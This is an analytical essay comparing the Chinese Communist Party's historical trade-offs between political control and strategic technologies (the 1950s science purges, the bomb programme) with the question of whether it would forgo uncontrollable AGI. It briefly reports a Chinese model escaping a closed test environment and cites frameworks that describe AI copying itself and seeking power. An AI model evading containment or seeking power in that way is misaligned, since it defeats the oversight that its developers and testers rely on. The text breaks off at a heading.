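# How the Chinese Communist Party has traded political control against strategic technology, and what that suggests about AGI

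## Party control, strategic technology and the question about AGI

The Chinese Communist Party has ruled China since 1949, and for much of that time it has wanted technologies whose makers or users it did not fully trust. It wanted nuclear weapons and needed scientists with foreign degrees to build them. It wanted the internet, which lets strangers talk to one another without official permission. Each time, its leaders had to decide how much authority over people to trade for how much of the technology. Those decisions are now relevant to a dispute over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The dispute is about whether the Party would decline to build AGI if it might take power out of the Party's hands.

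Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the Party has good reason to hold back from building AGI. In November 2024 a US congressional commission proposed that America race to AGI with a programme like the Manhattan Project. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, replied that this would be a suicide race. His longer essay, *The Hopium Wars*, distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively as soon as either one finishes. Tegmark considers AGI a suicide race because researchers are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it. If he is right, building AGI first never helps a country, because it loses anyway if its rival builds AGI and causes its own loss if the rival holds back.

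Tegmark expects that China and the United States could each stop their own companies from deploying AGI "purely out of national self-interest", much as both already set safety standards for drugs and aircraft. They could still pursue "tool AI" that people can control. He thinks uncontrolled AGI would probably overthrow "all current human power centers". The Party is one of those power centers, and it tolerates no rival on its own territory.

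The case against Tegmark starts from the Party's record. Nicholas Bequelin, a China specialist at Yale Law School, writes in The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* that the authorities saw early on that the internet could weaken their hold on information. They built the network and its censorship together, and gained the technology while keeping control. Bequelin adds that Chinese political thinking treats AI as one more instrument, with the Party answerable for its effects on society. He is not replying to Tegmark, and most of his evidence concerns people using technology for surveillance and censorship. That evidence tells us less about AI that might not do as its users wish.

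Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, thinks that AI could make an autocracy stronger. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns Superintelligent AI Could Fuel a 'Totalitarian Nightmare'*, his January 2026 essay describes a system that reads the world's electronic communications and detects dissent before it forms, with far fewer people than repression has needed until now. Amodei has a stake in the argument because he sells AI to governments and wants to keep advanced chips from China. If he is right, the Party has a motive to build the technology that Tegmark expects it to avoid.

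Rivalry is another motive. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that whoever leads on superintelligence (AI far above human ability) will dominate everyone else militarily. An older opinion column in the South China Morning Post, *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, had already concluded that Beijing must compete even at the risk of releasing a power it cannot control.

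Even if nobody can control AGI, Tegmark's conclusion therefore holds only if Party leaders believe this before anyone has built the system, and fear the outcome more than they fear an American lead. For a leader who sees a fair chance of keeping control, winning might be worth the gamble. There is some evidence of belief. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, carried a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it for the journal's own opinion. Two months earlier, Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) found that Chinese engineers and regulators were aware of the danger but intent on catching up with the United States first.

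### Two meanings of control

The word "control" causes much of the confusion in this dispute. Political control is the Party's ability to decide who may organise, publish, hold authority or command resources. It has never meant controlling everything. Bequelin describes officials who watch for social forces that might become destabilising, then accommodate them, channel them into state-run forms, or stamp them out. Chinese social media still carry a good deal of dissent, and national scandals get past the censorship. The authorities are much stricter about independent organisation.

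Human control of an AI system, as distinct from party control, means that the people responsible for the system can direct, correct and stop it. Xi Jinping, China's leader, meant this when he told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". Reuters reports the remark in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

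Either kind of control can fail while the other holds. Suppose a foreign intelligence service uses a model that obeys its every instruction to flood Chinese websites with invented rumours about senior officials. Humans would have perfect control of the model, but the Party would still have a serious political problem. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote about dangers of this sort. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) quotes his warning that hostile use of AI could threaten China's "political security, institutional security and ideological security". Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China* points out that Chen's essay does not mention human extinction.

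People can also lose some control of an AI system without anyone in Beijing losing authority. In August 2026, Reuters reports, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the barriers of a closed test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

Laws differ in the same way. In The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (February 2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, explains that California requires AI companies to plan for a system that exceeds human control, whereas Chinese rules concentrate on information control and data protection. But in May, Chinese regulators named "operational loss of control" as a risk in guidelines on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

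Tegmark argues that a large enough loss of human control over AGI would end the Party's political control along with everyone else's. The historical cases mostly concern political control over scientists, companies and users, so they are better evidence of how the Party treats people who develop or use a technology than of how it would treat a technology that no one can control.

### An exchange that runs both ways

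The Party has sometimes given up control to gain a technology. It sheltered weapons scientists from political campaigns that ruined their colleagues, and later let researchers and entrepreneurs make choices that officials had once made. At other times it has given up technology, or the growth that comes with it, to keep control, as when it blocked foreign internet platforms and banned private cryptocurrency.

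A single policy can combine political control with concessions to technology. Bequelin thinks that the authorities never aimed at total censorship partly because it would have cut Chinese scientists off from the openness they needed to catch up. They accepted some leakage so that research could benefit. A technology can also give the state more control than it takes away. Commercial platforms gave citizens new ways to complain in public, but they also gave the state records of where people go, whom they know and what they buy. The net effect on control has to be judged case by case.

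### Who decides

The Party and the Chinese state have separate offices, and the Party directs the state. The Party's Central Committee, which has about two hundred full members, meets in sessions called plenums to approve broad policy. Between plenums, the Politburo, a group of about two dozen senior leaders, makes the important decisions. A smaller Standing Committee under the general secretary leads the Politburo. Xi Jinping has been general secretary since 2012.

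The State Council, the government's cabinet, runs the ministries and turns Party priorities into plans. In August 2025 it published "AI Plus", a plan to spread AI through the economy, government and research. According to Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026), the targets are for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

The army, the People's Liberation Army, is the Party's own armed force. It takes its orders from the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs.

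The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and public AI services. It is both a state regulator and the office of a Party commission that Xi heads, so the same officials handle technical and political rules. In 2023 it issued rules requiring public chatbots and their underlying models to pass a review before release. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a chronology from a German institute that studies China, calls this a de facto licensing regime.

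### The cases in order

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four eras. The first two are a "Go-Go Era" of heavy investment and little regulation, and a "Crackdown Era" from 2020 to late 2022. The timeline below shows the period since 2017 alongside the older cases.

| Years | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1949 | Mao Zedong proclaims the People's Republic |
| 1955 | The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen returns from the United States |
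| 1956–1962 | The Party courts intellectuals, then turns on them; the Great Leap Forward ends in famine |
| 1964–1970 | China tests its first atomic bomb and launches its first satellite |
| 1966–1976 | The Cultural Revolution closes schools and universities across the country |
| 1978–1986 | Deng Xiaoping takes the lead, opens the economy to private business and backs the 863 Program for advanced research |
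| 1989 | The army crushes mass protests in Beijing |
| Late 1990s–early 2000s | The state builds the Great Firewall, which filters internet traffic with the rest of the world |
| 2009–2013 | The microblogging service Weibo grows to national importance, and the authorities then discipline its best-known users |
| 2013–2021 | Regulators restrict and finally ban cryptocurrency trading and mining; the central bank tests a digital yuan |
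| 2017 | The State Council publishes a national AI plan |
| 2020 | Regulators stop the stock-market listing of the finance company Ant Group |
| 2023 | The CAC begins to approve public chatbots |
| 2024 | A safety framework issued under the CAC's guidance includes loss of human control; the Chinese company DeepSeek releases its V3 model |
| 2025 | The State Council launches AI Plus |
| 2026 | Xi calls for lasting human control of AI; his security minister warns of its political dangers |

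### What AGI is, and why a ruling party might fear it

The argument depends on how AGI is defined. Tegmark follows the AI researcher Shane Legg in defining it as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. Euronews (2024), reporting on an interview with Tegmark, describes AGI as something that people could also lose control of. Including that possibility in the definition almost guarantees the conclusion that AGI threatens the Party. Legg's definition is more useful here because it leaves that question open.

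Translation makes it harder to tell what Chinese officials mean by AGI. The Chinese word for "general" in "artificial general intelligence", *tongyong*, suggests something in wide use, according to Bequelin, so an official who praises *tongyong* AI may only want useful software in every factory. Company researchers seem to mean more than that. Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI firms have begun to take AGI seriously as a goal, but not yet superintelligence.

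A ruling party's most familiar worry is speech. The South China Morning Post column describes a Chinese web platform that withdrew a chatbot after the bot said the Chinese dream was to live in America. The problem is worse at scale. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) summarises the security ministry's concern that AI could produce persuasive, varied and apparently human discourse so cheaply that it would threaten the Party's governing position.

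The risk of politically awkward speech has not been enough to make the Party give up language models. In 2023 some Western writers on AI safety inferred that Beijing would shut down any powerful model, since no developer could guarantee that it would never say something forbidden. But the CAC approved Baidu's ERNIE Bot and ten other models that summer. Zhou Li (2026) recounts in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* that by 2026 Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu were all releasing strong models with open weights, which anyone can download and run.

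AGI might also concentrate power in whoever runs it. Amodei imagines a state or company controlling a "country of geniuses in a datacentre", with the combined ability of tens of millions of highly skilled people. The Party keeps Chinese companies dependent through licences, credit and access to policymakers, but a company that owned such a system would be much harder to control. If the state owned it, the danger would come from officials. If repression needs fewer people, the leadership relies on fewer loyal officials, but fewer disloyal ones could also use the system against it.

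An AI system might also act on its own. The framework of September 2024 includes the risk that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power, in competition with humans. Its 2025 edition adds the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". Chinese regulators have therefore described Tegmark's scenario in writing, but it is much harder to know whether the Politburo would give it much weight against military and economic advantage.

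Job losses could become a problem for the Party sooner than any of this. Vedomosti reports that Chen Deli of DeepSeek told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that AI might eliminate most jobs within ten to twenty years and shake society to its foundations. Bequelin calls economic development the Party's "ultimate social pacifier", and a party that relies on rising living standards has cause to worry about mass unemployment even if every AI system works exactly as instructed.

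### Five questions for each case

The cases run from physics institutes to digital money, and a comparison needs the same questions each time:

1. What did the Party want from the technology?
2. What did it fear?
3. Which controls did it relax, and which did it build?
4. What did that cost?
5. Where did the arrangement fail?

The last one is easy to skip. Tegmark's opponents say the Party always ends up with both the technology and the control, and a history covering only the successes would support that claim too readily.

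Ant Group, the finance affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, illustrates these questions. The Party wanted the growth and new services that private technology companies brought, but it feared that the company and its founder, Jack Ma, would have too much power of their own. In 2020 regulators stopped Ant's stock market listing and forced it to restructure, and Ma largely disappeared from public view for about five years.

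The economic damage is harder to measure. The Diplomat (2024) links the wider regulatory drive to a collapse in new Chinese companies, from over 51,000 in 2018 to a projected 260 in 2024, and to a fall in fundraising by yuan-denominated venture funds, from $125 billion in 2017 to $5.38 billion in 2024. Both comparisons begin before the move against Ant, and China also went through a pandemic and a property slump in those years, so the crackdown can explain only part of the damage. The crackdown's failure was that regulators could not frighten one founder without frightening the rest. "The whole industry has just died before our eyes," an executive in Beijing told the Financial Times. The Carnegie Endowment found that by July 2025 China's leaders had regained confidence in the country's AI, but a weak economy was threatening its funding.

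## What political campaigns did to science, 1956–1962

Some sixty years before it moved against Ant Group, the Party frightened China's scientists, whose skills it also needed. In January 1956 Premier Zhou Enlai asked them to help plan the country's research. Over the next three years officials branded more than half a million people "rightists", including several of China's best chemists and geologists. In February 1962 Zhou again assured scientists that the Party trusted them.

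The Party already distrusted scientists before the People's Republic drew up its first science plan. Many senior scientists had degrees from the United States, China's enemy in the Korean War. *Theory Attached to Practice* (Wang 2018) describes the "Thought Remolding" campaign of 1951–52, in which colleagues and former students denounced senior scientists until the scientists confessed to worshipping America or pursuing science for its own sake. A scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research body, and his wife killed themselves, and one of the Academy's vice presidents attempted suicide. Party leaders then eased the pressure inside the Academy but not in the universities, and Academy scientists again fared better than university scientists in 1957.

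### Courting the scientists

Zhou's speech of 14 January 1956, to a Party conference on intellectuals, was much friendlier. He said most intellectuals already belonged to the working class, which in Party doctrine meant they were politically reliable. He criticised officials who kept scientists busy with simple production problems and warned that technology could make no fundamental progress without theoretical research. He also wanted scientists' help with a project he could not mention, the atomic bomb that Mao had secretly decided to build a year earlier.

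Zhou wanted both better research and firmer Party direction, and in 1956 he saw no conflict between them. In the published text of his report, he begins by explaining that the Party had called the conference to strengthen its leadership over intellectuals and over scientific and cultural work as a whole.

He also called for a science plan for 1956 to 1967 to bring China's most needed fields close to the level of the Soviet Union and other powers. Drafting it led to an argument over who should choose research topics. Boris Lazarenko, the Academy's chief Soviet adviser, proposed a framework of fifty projects. In March several leading physicists, most of them trained in America, objected that it left out basic science. Two weeks later Lazarenko replied that the draft only made arrangements for disciplines and missed the key problems. Chinese administrators leaned towards his view and drew up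 fifty-five applied tasks under the slogan "tasks leading disciplines".

When the planners briefed Zhou, he asked what would happen to disciplines that did not fall under any task. They then added a fifty-sixth task, on basic theory, with about a dozen topics in subjects such as physics, chemistry and mathematics. Wang cannot tell whether the physicists' complaints prompted Zhou's question, but the physicists got part of what they wanted, even though they had argued with a Soviet adviser when officials treated Soviet advice as nearly final.

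The Party also offered material benefits. Yeager (2021), in *Knowledge Capital in Socialist China*, finds that scholars had begun pressing officials about poor housing, low pay and long hours by the end of 1955, and that central leaders made a real effort to respond in 1956. Engineers in heavy industry gained a great deal, while artists mostly got promises. Some local Party officials resented these concessions. Many of these officials came from peasant or working-class families and had little schooling. A few refused to pay wage increases that their superiors had approved.

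### The Qingdao genetics meeting

The Party made its largest concession in genetics, where it had also done some of its worst damage. The Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected the genetics of Gregor Mendel and the American Thomas Hunt Morgan, and taught that an organism's environment could change what it passed on to its offspring. His followers presented this as the doctrine of Ivan Michurin, a Russian plant breeder.

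Hu Huakai's history of ideological attacks on Chinese science, *破而不立，欲速不达* (2020), traces how Lysenko's doctrine became compulsory. Le Tianyu, who ran Beijing Agricultural University, shut down its courses in Morgan's genetics and silenced colleagues who disagreed. One of them, the population geneticist Li Jingjun, left for Hong Kong in March 1950 and later moved to the United States. The Party dismissed Le a year later for bullying, not for his scientific views. In July 1952 the education ministry told agricultural colleges to replace genetics and plant breeding with "Darwinism" and Michurin's methods. Research based on Morgan's work stopped, and some institutes had to abandon their crossbreeding experiments. When the botanist Hu Xiansu cautioned readers about Lysenko in a 1955 textbook, Soviet experts protested, and most copies were confiscated and destroyed.

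The retreat began in March 1956, when an East German official told Kang Sheng, a senior Chinese leader, that the Soviet attacks on Mendel had been wrong. Mao asked the Party's Propaganda Department to discuss the point. In late April he proposed the Hundred Flowers policy, which would "let a hundred flowers bloom" in the arts and "a hundred schools contend" in scholarship. In May Lu Dingyi, the head of propaganda, told scientists, doctors and writers that natural science had no class character, so nobody should call a theory bourgeois or proletarian. Zhou said that if Lysenko turned out to be wrong, the Party should apologise to the botanist Hu Xiansu. In July a vice president of the Academy visited Hu at home and admitted that the criticism had gone too far.

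In August the Propaganda Department and the Academy brought both camps of geneticists to Qingdao. Yu Guangyuan, who ran the department's science office, announced that Morgan's school was no longer labelled "idealist", a serious charge in a state whose official philosophy was materialism. He added that the Party would pass no resolutions on scientific questions and would leave scientists to debate them.

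The Qingdao meeting ended Lysenko's official monopoly in China, eight years before Soviet leaders abandoned him. But Morgan's school owed its freedom to a propaganda official's announcement, so another official could presumably take it away. In 1958 several universities revived the attacks on Morgan's genetics, and a vice minister of agriculture favoured a conference to reverse the Qingdao result. Other departments objected, and the conference never took place.

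### From invitation to purge

In the spring of 1957, Mao went further and invited people outside the Party to criticise its officials. Wu (2017), in *Blooming, Contending, and Staying Silent*, links this to the Hungarian uprising of late 1956, which Mao hoped to avoid repeating by letting people complain early. The CIA's paper *The Failure of the Chinese Communist Liberalization Program* notes that the authorities now offered scientists and other professionals some freedom to speak on matters outside their own fields. That made the invitation more dangerous than anything offered at Qingdao. Many scholars hesitated, and the sociologist Fei Xiaotong reported that some suspected a trap in which the Party would collect their opinions to use in the next campaign.

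Much of what they eventually said was modest. At South China Normal University, Party officials gathered some professors on 1 June to hear their complaints. One said that teachers without administrative posts had too many classes to do research, and another complained about large classes and unmotivated students. A third, Xie Shuwu, hoped that scholars and the state would keep negotiating the rules of the new society. Yeager thinks practical grievances like these mattered more to most intellectuals than free speech did.

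On 5 July Guo Moruo, the Academy's president, denounced "some scientists" for believing that research needed neither planning nor leadership and for wanting "absolute personal freedom". Propaganda officials had drafted his speech, so it may well exaggerate what those scientists believed, but it does show that the Party would not tolerate demands for research free of political direction.

By then the counterattack was a month old. On 8 June Mao had told Party officials in *Muster Our Forces to Repulse the Rightists' Wild Attacks* (1957) that about fifteen days of open criticism would be enough. Wu accepts the historian Shen Zhihua's view that Mao had changed his mind before students began to speak out, although their protests hardened his stance. On 9 July Mao extended the campaign to natural scientists. The circular he drafted called for a counterattack on those who had attacked the Party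 politically or academically, provided the facts were accurate. Deng Xiaoping, who later led China, directed much of the purge.

### What a label meant

The proviso about accurate facts offered little protection because the offence was so loosely defined. The Central Committee did not issue its *Circular of the CCP CC about the criteria for naming Rightists* (1957) until 15 October, four months into the campaign. Before then, people denounced one another at meetings, and local officials had to decide which remarks counted as an attack on socialism.

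They also had Mao's estimates to guide them. In March 1957 he put the share of China's five million intellectuals who stubbornly opposed socialism at 1 to 3 per cent. By mid-May he was writing that rightists made up 1, 3, 5 or even 10 per cent, depending on the circumstances. The writer Shao Yanxiang, in a preface to Zhu Zheng's history of the campaign, gives the official count of people labelled rightists in 1957 and 1958 as more than 530,000. That is roughly a tenth of five million, and Shao believes the total came from Mao's upper estimate, which would mean that the estimate served as a quota.

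Wang puts the total number of people labelled rightists at about 550,000, and Shao mentions claims that it was far higher. The "one in ten" figure is only approximate, because officials also labelled peasants in rural Henan, so the total includes people who were not intellectuals.

A rightist might go to a labour camp, do manual work under supervision, or keep a job in which superiors restricted and watched him. Colleagues learned to avoid him. Wu writes that this marginal existence lasted more than two decades for the student critics of 1957.

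Being labelled a rightist could also discredit a person's scientific work. Xu Lizhi, a young mathematician in north-eastern China, had published advice on studying mathematics in a journal in 1957. After he was labelled a rightist, the journal printed four articles attacking him and his advice. At Tsinghua University in Beijing, examiners combed through the publications of the mechanics expert Qian Weichang and concluded that his errors proved the need for correct politics.

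### Whom the Academy could protect

The Party's leaders agreed to spare some accomplished scientists. Zhang Jinfu, the Academy's Party secretary, appealed to Mao, arguing that China had too few such people to lose. Wang calls the appeal bold and successful. Zhang wrote in a 1989 memoir that the Central Committee had approved the Academy's measures to protect scientists. He had good reason to remember the episode favorably, but his account agrees with Wang's.

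The protection had limits even inside the Academy. At its Beijing institutions, 167 people were still labelled rightists, including eleven senior researchers at the level of professor or associate professor. The small share of senior researchers is consistent with a policy of sheltering them, although any research institute has more junior staff to accuse. University scientists fared worse. Hu Huakai's list of rightists also includes famous scientists, among them the chemists Zeng Zhaolun and Yuan Hanqing, the geologists Xie Jiarong and Huang Jiqing, and Li Zong'en, a specialist in tropical disease.

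Fang Lizhi was a junior, little-known physicist. He graduated from Peking University in 1956 and went straight into nuclear physics, a field the government prized for its military uses and kept largely secret. In 1957, after the Party had asked people to criticise it, he and some friends drafted a critical letter to its leaders. Irving Lerch, who reviewed Fang's memoir, suspects that the authorities wanted to punish Peking University for harbouring rightist opinion and that the letter made Fang an easy target. They removed him from the secret work and sent him to labour on a farm.

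Fang's case shows that working on a top-priority project did not protect everyone on it. The argument from scarcity applied to scientists with a record of achievement, and he was only a year out of university. But the authorities kept him in science, assigning him in 1958 to the new University of Science and Technology of China, where he stayed for 28 years. They sent him away to do farm work four times in two decades, and he gave up nuclear physics, the field for which the state had picked him, then lasers, before settling on astrophysics. By 1979 the Party had restored his membership.

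### Red and expert

In October 1957 Mao told a meeting of state leaders that intellectuals must be both "red" and "expert", meaning politically committed as well as professionally competent. In practice the slogan let activists treat expertise as evidence of guilt, because they could accuse a scientist absorbed in research of neglecting politics.

Universities held debates on the subject that winter. In March 1958 the Party launched a drive against waste and conservatism, and students and staff wrote "big-character posters", large handwritten denunciations pasted on campus walls. Hu Huakai reports 287,000 of them at Peking University within eleven days. Physics students there demanded to know why their classmates had heard of Einstein but not of Marx. The total across 34 Beijing colleges passed seven million, nearly six hundred for each teacher undergoing reform. More distinguished professors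 tended to receive more posters.

The Great Leap Forward began in 1958 as an attempt to multiply farm and factory output through mass effort. A campaign to "pull out white flags", meaning people who put expertise before politics, accompanied it. At the Academy's mathematics institute, activists attacked the director, Hua Luogeng, for encouraging work on Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. They called this the study of "the ancients, foreigners and the dead". Chen Jingrun, a young researcher there, was labelled a "little white flag" and had to leave the institute for a time.

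Students took over some of the teaching. Reviewers at Wuhan University's chemistry department claimed to have found more than 7,000 errors in twenty courses. Peking University cancelled Wang Zhuxi's thermodynamics lectures and asked physics students who had not yet studied the subject to write a rival set of notes. At Lanzhou University, activists beat professors and made them stand on the legs of upturned stools.

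Not everyone gave in. Lu Huilin, a Hunan medical professor who had studied with Morgan, refused to call his own views bourgeois. He told his critics that he would change his mind when somebody refuted Morgan's theory, and that nobody had. Hu Huakai thinks the Qingdao meeting helped give people like him the confidence to resist.

The Great Leap Forward damaged research less uniformly than it damaged teaching. Zhang concedes that it hurt theoretical work. But in 1958 the Academy and several universities began a basic research project to synthesise bovine insulin. The Academy's leaders defended the project by citing Friedrich Engels and appealing to national prestige, which mattered a lot in the year after Sputnik. The work continued into the Cultural Revolution. Scientists who could justify their research in the Party's terms still had some room to do it.

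### The repair

Party leaders began to doubt the campaigns before the famine was fully apparent. On 22 December 1958 Mao read a report about a physics group at Tsinghua that had treated its teachers too harshly, and he suggested that every university and research institute discuss it. Six days later Zhou told officials that pulling out "white flags" among professors was wrong and must stop immediately. Many officials were slow to stop. In August 1960 Hunan's provincial officials were still sending Beijing reports on their campaigns against local professors, apparently without expecting a rebuke.

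There was no formal settlement until the Politburo approved the Fourteen Articles on Science on 6 July 1961. The articles forbade officials to put political labels on people in scientific disputes or to settle arguments by majority pressure. They also set out what "red and expert" required and accepted research with no foreseeable use if it deepened understanding of the world. Lu Dingyi apologised in person to Wang Zhuxi for the attacks on his thermodynamics course.

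The Articles came from Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of civilian and military science. Wang says Nie acted because the Great Leap was harming what officials called "advanced technologies", their code for nuclear weapons and missiles. Pressure had also grown because the Soviet Union decided in 1959 to withdraw its nuclear assistance, so China could no longer count on foreign experts to replace its own scientists, and because the famine had discredited the Leap as a whole. Wang gives the famine more weight than the Soviet withdrawal, and it better explains why the relaxation reached well beyond weapons research.

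At a conference in Guangzhou in February 1962, Zhou and the vice premier Chen Yi told scientists that they were no longer bourgeois and belonged to the working people. Zhou had said much the same in January 1956, but that assurance had protected them for less than eighteen months. Nothing agreed at Guangzhou prevented Mao from changing his mind again.

In 1963 the Academy tried to write its gains into its rules. It reserved 15 to 20 per cent of its work for basic research and another 35 to 45 per cent for "applied basic research", a category broad enough to include much theoretical work.

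### How deep the damage went

Hu Huakai comes close to saying that the Party crippled Chinese science for a generation. He argues that the critics claimed to be clearing the way for faster progress but obstructed it. His case is strongest for genetics, where the state shut down the whole discipline's teaching and research for about four years and left its leading figures exposed to attack long afterwards. It is weaker for science as a whole, since he documents denunciations and cancelled courses more fully than lost research. China also tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and continued the insulin project, which would have been hard with a crippled scientific community. But leaders gave weapons research special protection, so the bomb is poor evidence about conditions in ordinary university departments.

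Scientists and other intellectuals petitioned, wrote letters and bargained over pay and conditions throughout the 1950s, and Yeager argues that many of their gains survived the Anti-Rightist Campaign. He blames most of the hostility toward them on low-ranking officials, whom central leaders often had to restrain. In his account, only a small fraction of intellectuals were labelled rightists, and only some of those were punished.

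That last claim is hard to reconcile with a count of half a million people labeled rightists, even allowing for the peasants among them. Yeager's study also ends in 1959, when most of the student critics' years as outcasts were still to come. Shanghai, where he did most of his archival work, was often quicker than other places to help intellectuals. And Mao himself, rather than a resentful junior official, ordered the counterattack on natural scientists.

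The Academy's record supports Yeager's claim that bargaining continued. Zhang Jinfu won protection for some of his senior staff at the height of the purge, and the geneticists formally kept most of what they had gained at Qingdao, though not in every classroom. These successes depended on skills that the Party could not easily replace and a patron who could reach Mao or Zhou. A graduate like Fang had neither, and scientists at provincial universities seldom had such a patron. Bargaining could also protect research topics, but not criticism of the Party.

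The Party decided to build the bomb two years before the purge, so wanting a strategic technology did not by itself make it tolerant of the people who could supply it. In 1957 it still expected Soviet experts to do much of the work, and it could manage without some of its own. The purge also weakened scientists' ability to bargain with the Party later. Yeager finds that they did not again apply collective pressure as they had in 1956, because younger scholars, raised on revolutionary politics, and their elders had come to distrust each other. Scientists relied more on patrons such as Zhang and Nie, who themselves came under attack in the Cultural Revolution.

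## How the nuclear, missile and satellite programme was shielded from politics

Nie Rongzhen was probably the most useful patron a Chinese scientist could have in the early 1960s, because he ran the weapons programme. The Party wanted nuclear weapons badly enough to keep funding them through a famine. It also spared many of the people building them the attacks their colleagues elsewhere faced. That protection began to fail in 1966, and some of the programme's best people died.

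The Chinese government calls the programme "Two Bombs, One Satellite". Savina (2024) explains in *Commemorating the PRC's first artificial satellite* that the two bombs originally meant the atomic bomb and the missile, whose Chinese names share the syllable *dan*. Many people take the second bomb to be the hydrogen bomb.

### Why China wanted the bomb

On 14 January 1955 Zhou Enlai called the nuclear physicist Qian Sanqiang and the geologist Li Siguang to his office. Qian described the state of nuclear science abroad and in China. According to a biography of Qian that Wang draws on, Zhou listed the nuclear threats that China believed it had received from the United States. The list began with President Truman's in the Korean War and included three from 1954, over the battle of Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, China's shelling of the Nationalist-held island of Jinmen, and its sentencing of thirteen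 captured American pilots for espionage.

One item on the list was doubtful. Zhou told the scientists that John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, had tried to send China a nuclear warning in 1953 through India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru. Nehru denied that Dulles had given him such a message, and declassified accounts of their meeting support him. But Zhou was right about the danger, because in May 1953 the Eisenhower administration had decided in principle to consider using nuclear weapons if the Korean armistice talks broke down.

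The next day Mao told the two scientists that he and the other leaders were like primary school pupils who had come for a lesson. The leaders passed round a sample of uranium and laughed when Qian, with the sample in his pocket, set off a Geiger counter. Then Mao decided to go ahead. He expected Soviet help, but said that China could succeed without it.

Threats were only part of the reason for the decision. *Asymmetric catch-up in strategic battlefields* (Jiao and Sun, 2025) reports that Mao had watched a film of a Soviet test on his first visit to Moscow in 1949. He remarked afterwards that the bomb could frighten a lot of people and that China might make a few as well. By January 1955 he also had better reason to think China could build one. Geologists had found uranium in southern China three months earlier, and Moscow was about to agree to supply a research reactor and a particle accelerator.

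### Soviet help and its end

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told the Chinese in 1954 that building their own bomb would be a waste, since the Soviet nuclear umbrella covered the whole socialist camp. He became more generous in 1957, after Beijing backed him in a power struggle in Moscow. That October the Soviet Union agreed to help China build a complete nuclear industry. It sent equipment and nearly a thousand specialists.

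On 20 June 1959 Moscow wrote to China that it was withholding a sample bomb and the accompanying technical data to avoid upsetting talks with Washington and London on a nuclear test ban. In July 1960 it decided to recall its specialists. Chinese leaders named their own bomb effort Project 596, after the year and month of the letter.

In *The Bomb is Back*, Tong Zhao (2026) thinks that Mao had frightened Khrushchev. Mao had said that a nuclear war that killed half of humanity would be acceptable if it led to the victory of socialism. Jiao and Sun, who work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, do not mention this and accuse Khrushchev of trying to use nuclear weapons to control China. The test-ban talks and Mao's remarks may both have mattered, since a government negotiating limits on nuclear weapons had little reason to arm an ally who talked about nuclear war in this way.

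Chinese writers disagree about how much the Soviet Union contributed, and Jiao and Sun's own account is not entirely consistent. They quote Nie's recollection that Moscow supplied many key weapons technologies, but later write that China got no core technology from abroad. The official history of China's nuclear industry (1987), translated by the US government's JPRS in *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), is closer to Nie's recollection. When the Soviets left, the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was largely complete and had most of its equipment. For the reactor that was to make plutonium, the other possible bomb material, workers had only dug the pit and poured a concrete base.

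### First claim on everything

Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. The Lanzhou plant separated it by gaseous diffusion. Pumps push a uranium gas through thousands of fine membranes, and the molecules containing the lighter uranium-235 get through slightly faster. The Second Ministry of Machine Building, the nuclear ministry, put its people and materials into this plant and suspended construction of the plutonium reactor.

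The Lanzhou plant could not start without uranium hexafluoride gas, which Moscow had promised to supply at first. The ministry therefore asked two research institutes to make it in improvised workshops while builders were still building the proper factory. Staff called this "riding a donkey in search of a horse". One institute designed and built a workshop for the first chemical step in three months and finished a second workshop, for the next step, by the end of 1960. The other institute produced usable hexafluoride that December. Lanzhou delivered its first sufficiently enriched uranium on 14 January 1964.

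The programme drew freely on people as well as materials. The central authorities staffed a nuclear weapons institute in Beijing with researchers and engineers from ministries, universities and laboratories all over the country. The institute had no test site, so it borrowed a firing range from the army's engineers, and it used another institute's instruments for its neutron experiments. Some leaders of the bomb work came from a theory group that Qian Sanqiang had set up in the early 1950s. The group had been controversial during the Thought Remolding campaign, when activists attacked theory as useless, and Qian later felt that the bombs had vindicated him.

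Nie could move resources like this because he held so many posts. From 1958 he headed the defence science commission, which supervised the nuclear ministry, the missile academy and the test base at Lop Nur in the far west. He was also a vice premier and ran the civilian science commission. If a university and a weapons institute wanted the same physicists, both could bring the dispute to him.

Weapons research took place at closed sites. Tong Zhao compares the best known, Base 221 on the high plateau of Qinghai in north-west China, to Los Alamos, where American scientists built the first atomic bombs. Wei Shijie, a 23-year-old physics graduate, went to Base 221 in 1964. His autobiographical novel, *Youth in the Forbidden Zone*, describes salaries several times those of physicists outside the programme, and supplies of Maotai, a tightly rationed liquor. Tong Zhao warns that parts of the novel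 may be invented but finds that its main events match the historical record. He also notes that lavish spending on the programme continued through the Great Leap Forward, while at least 30 million people starved.

### The dispute over whether to continue

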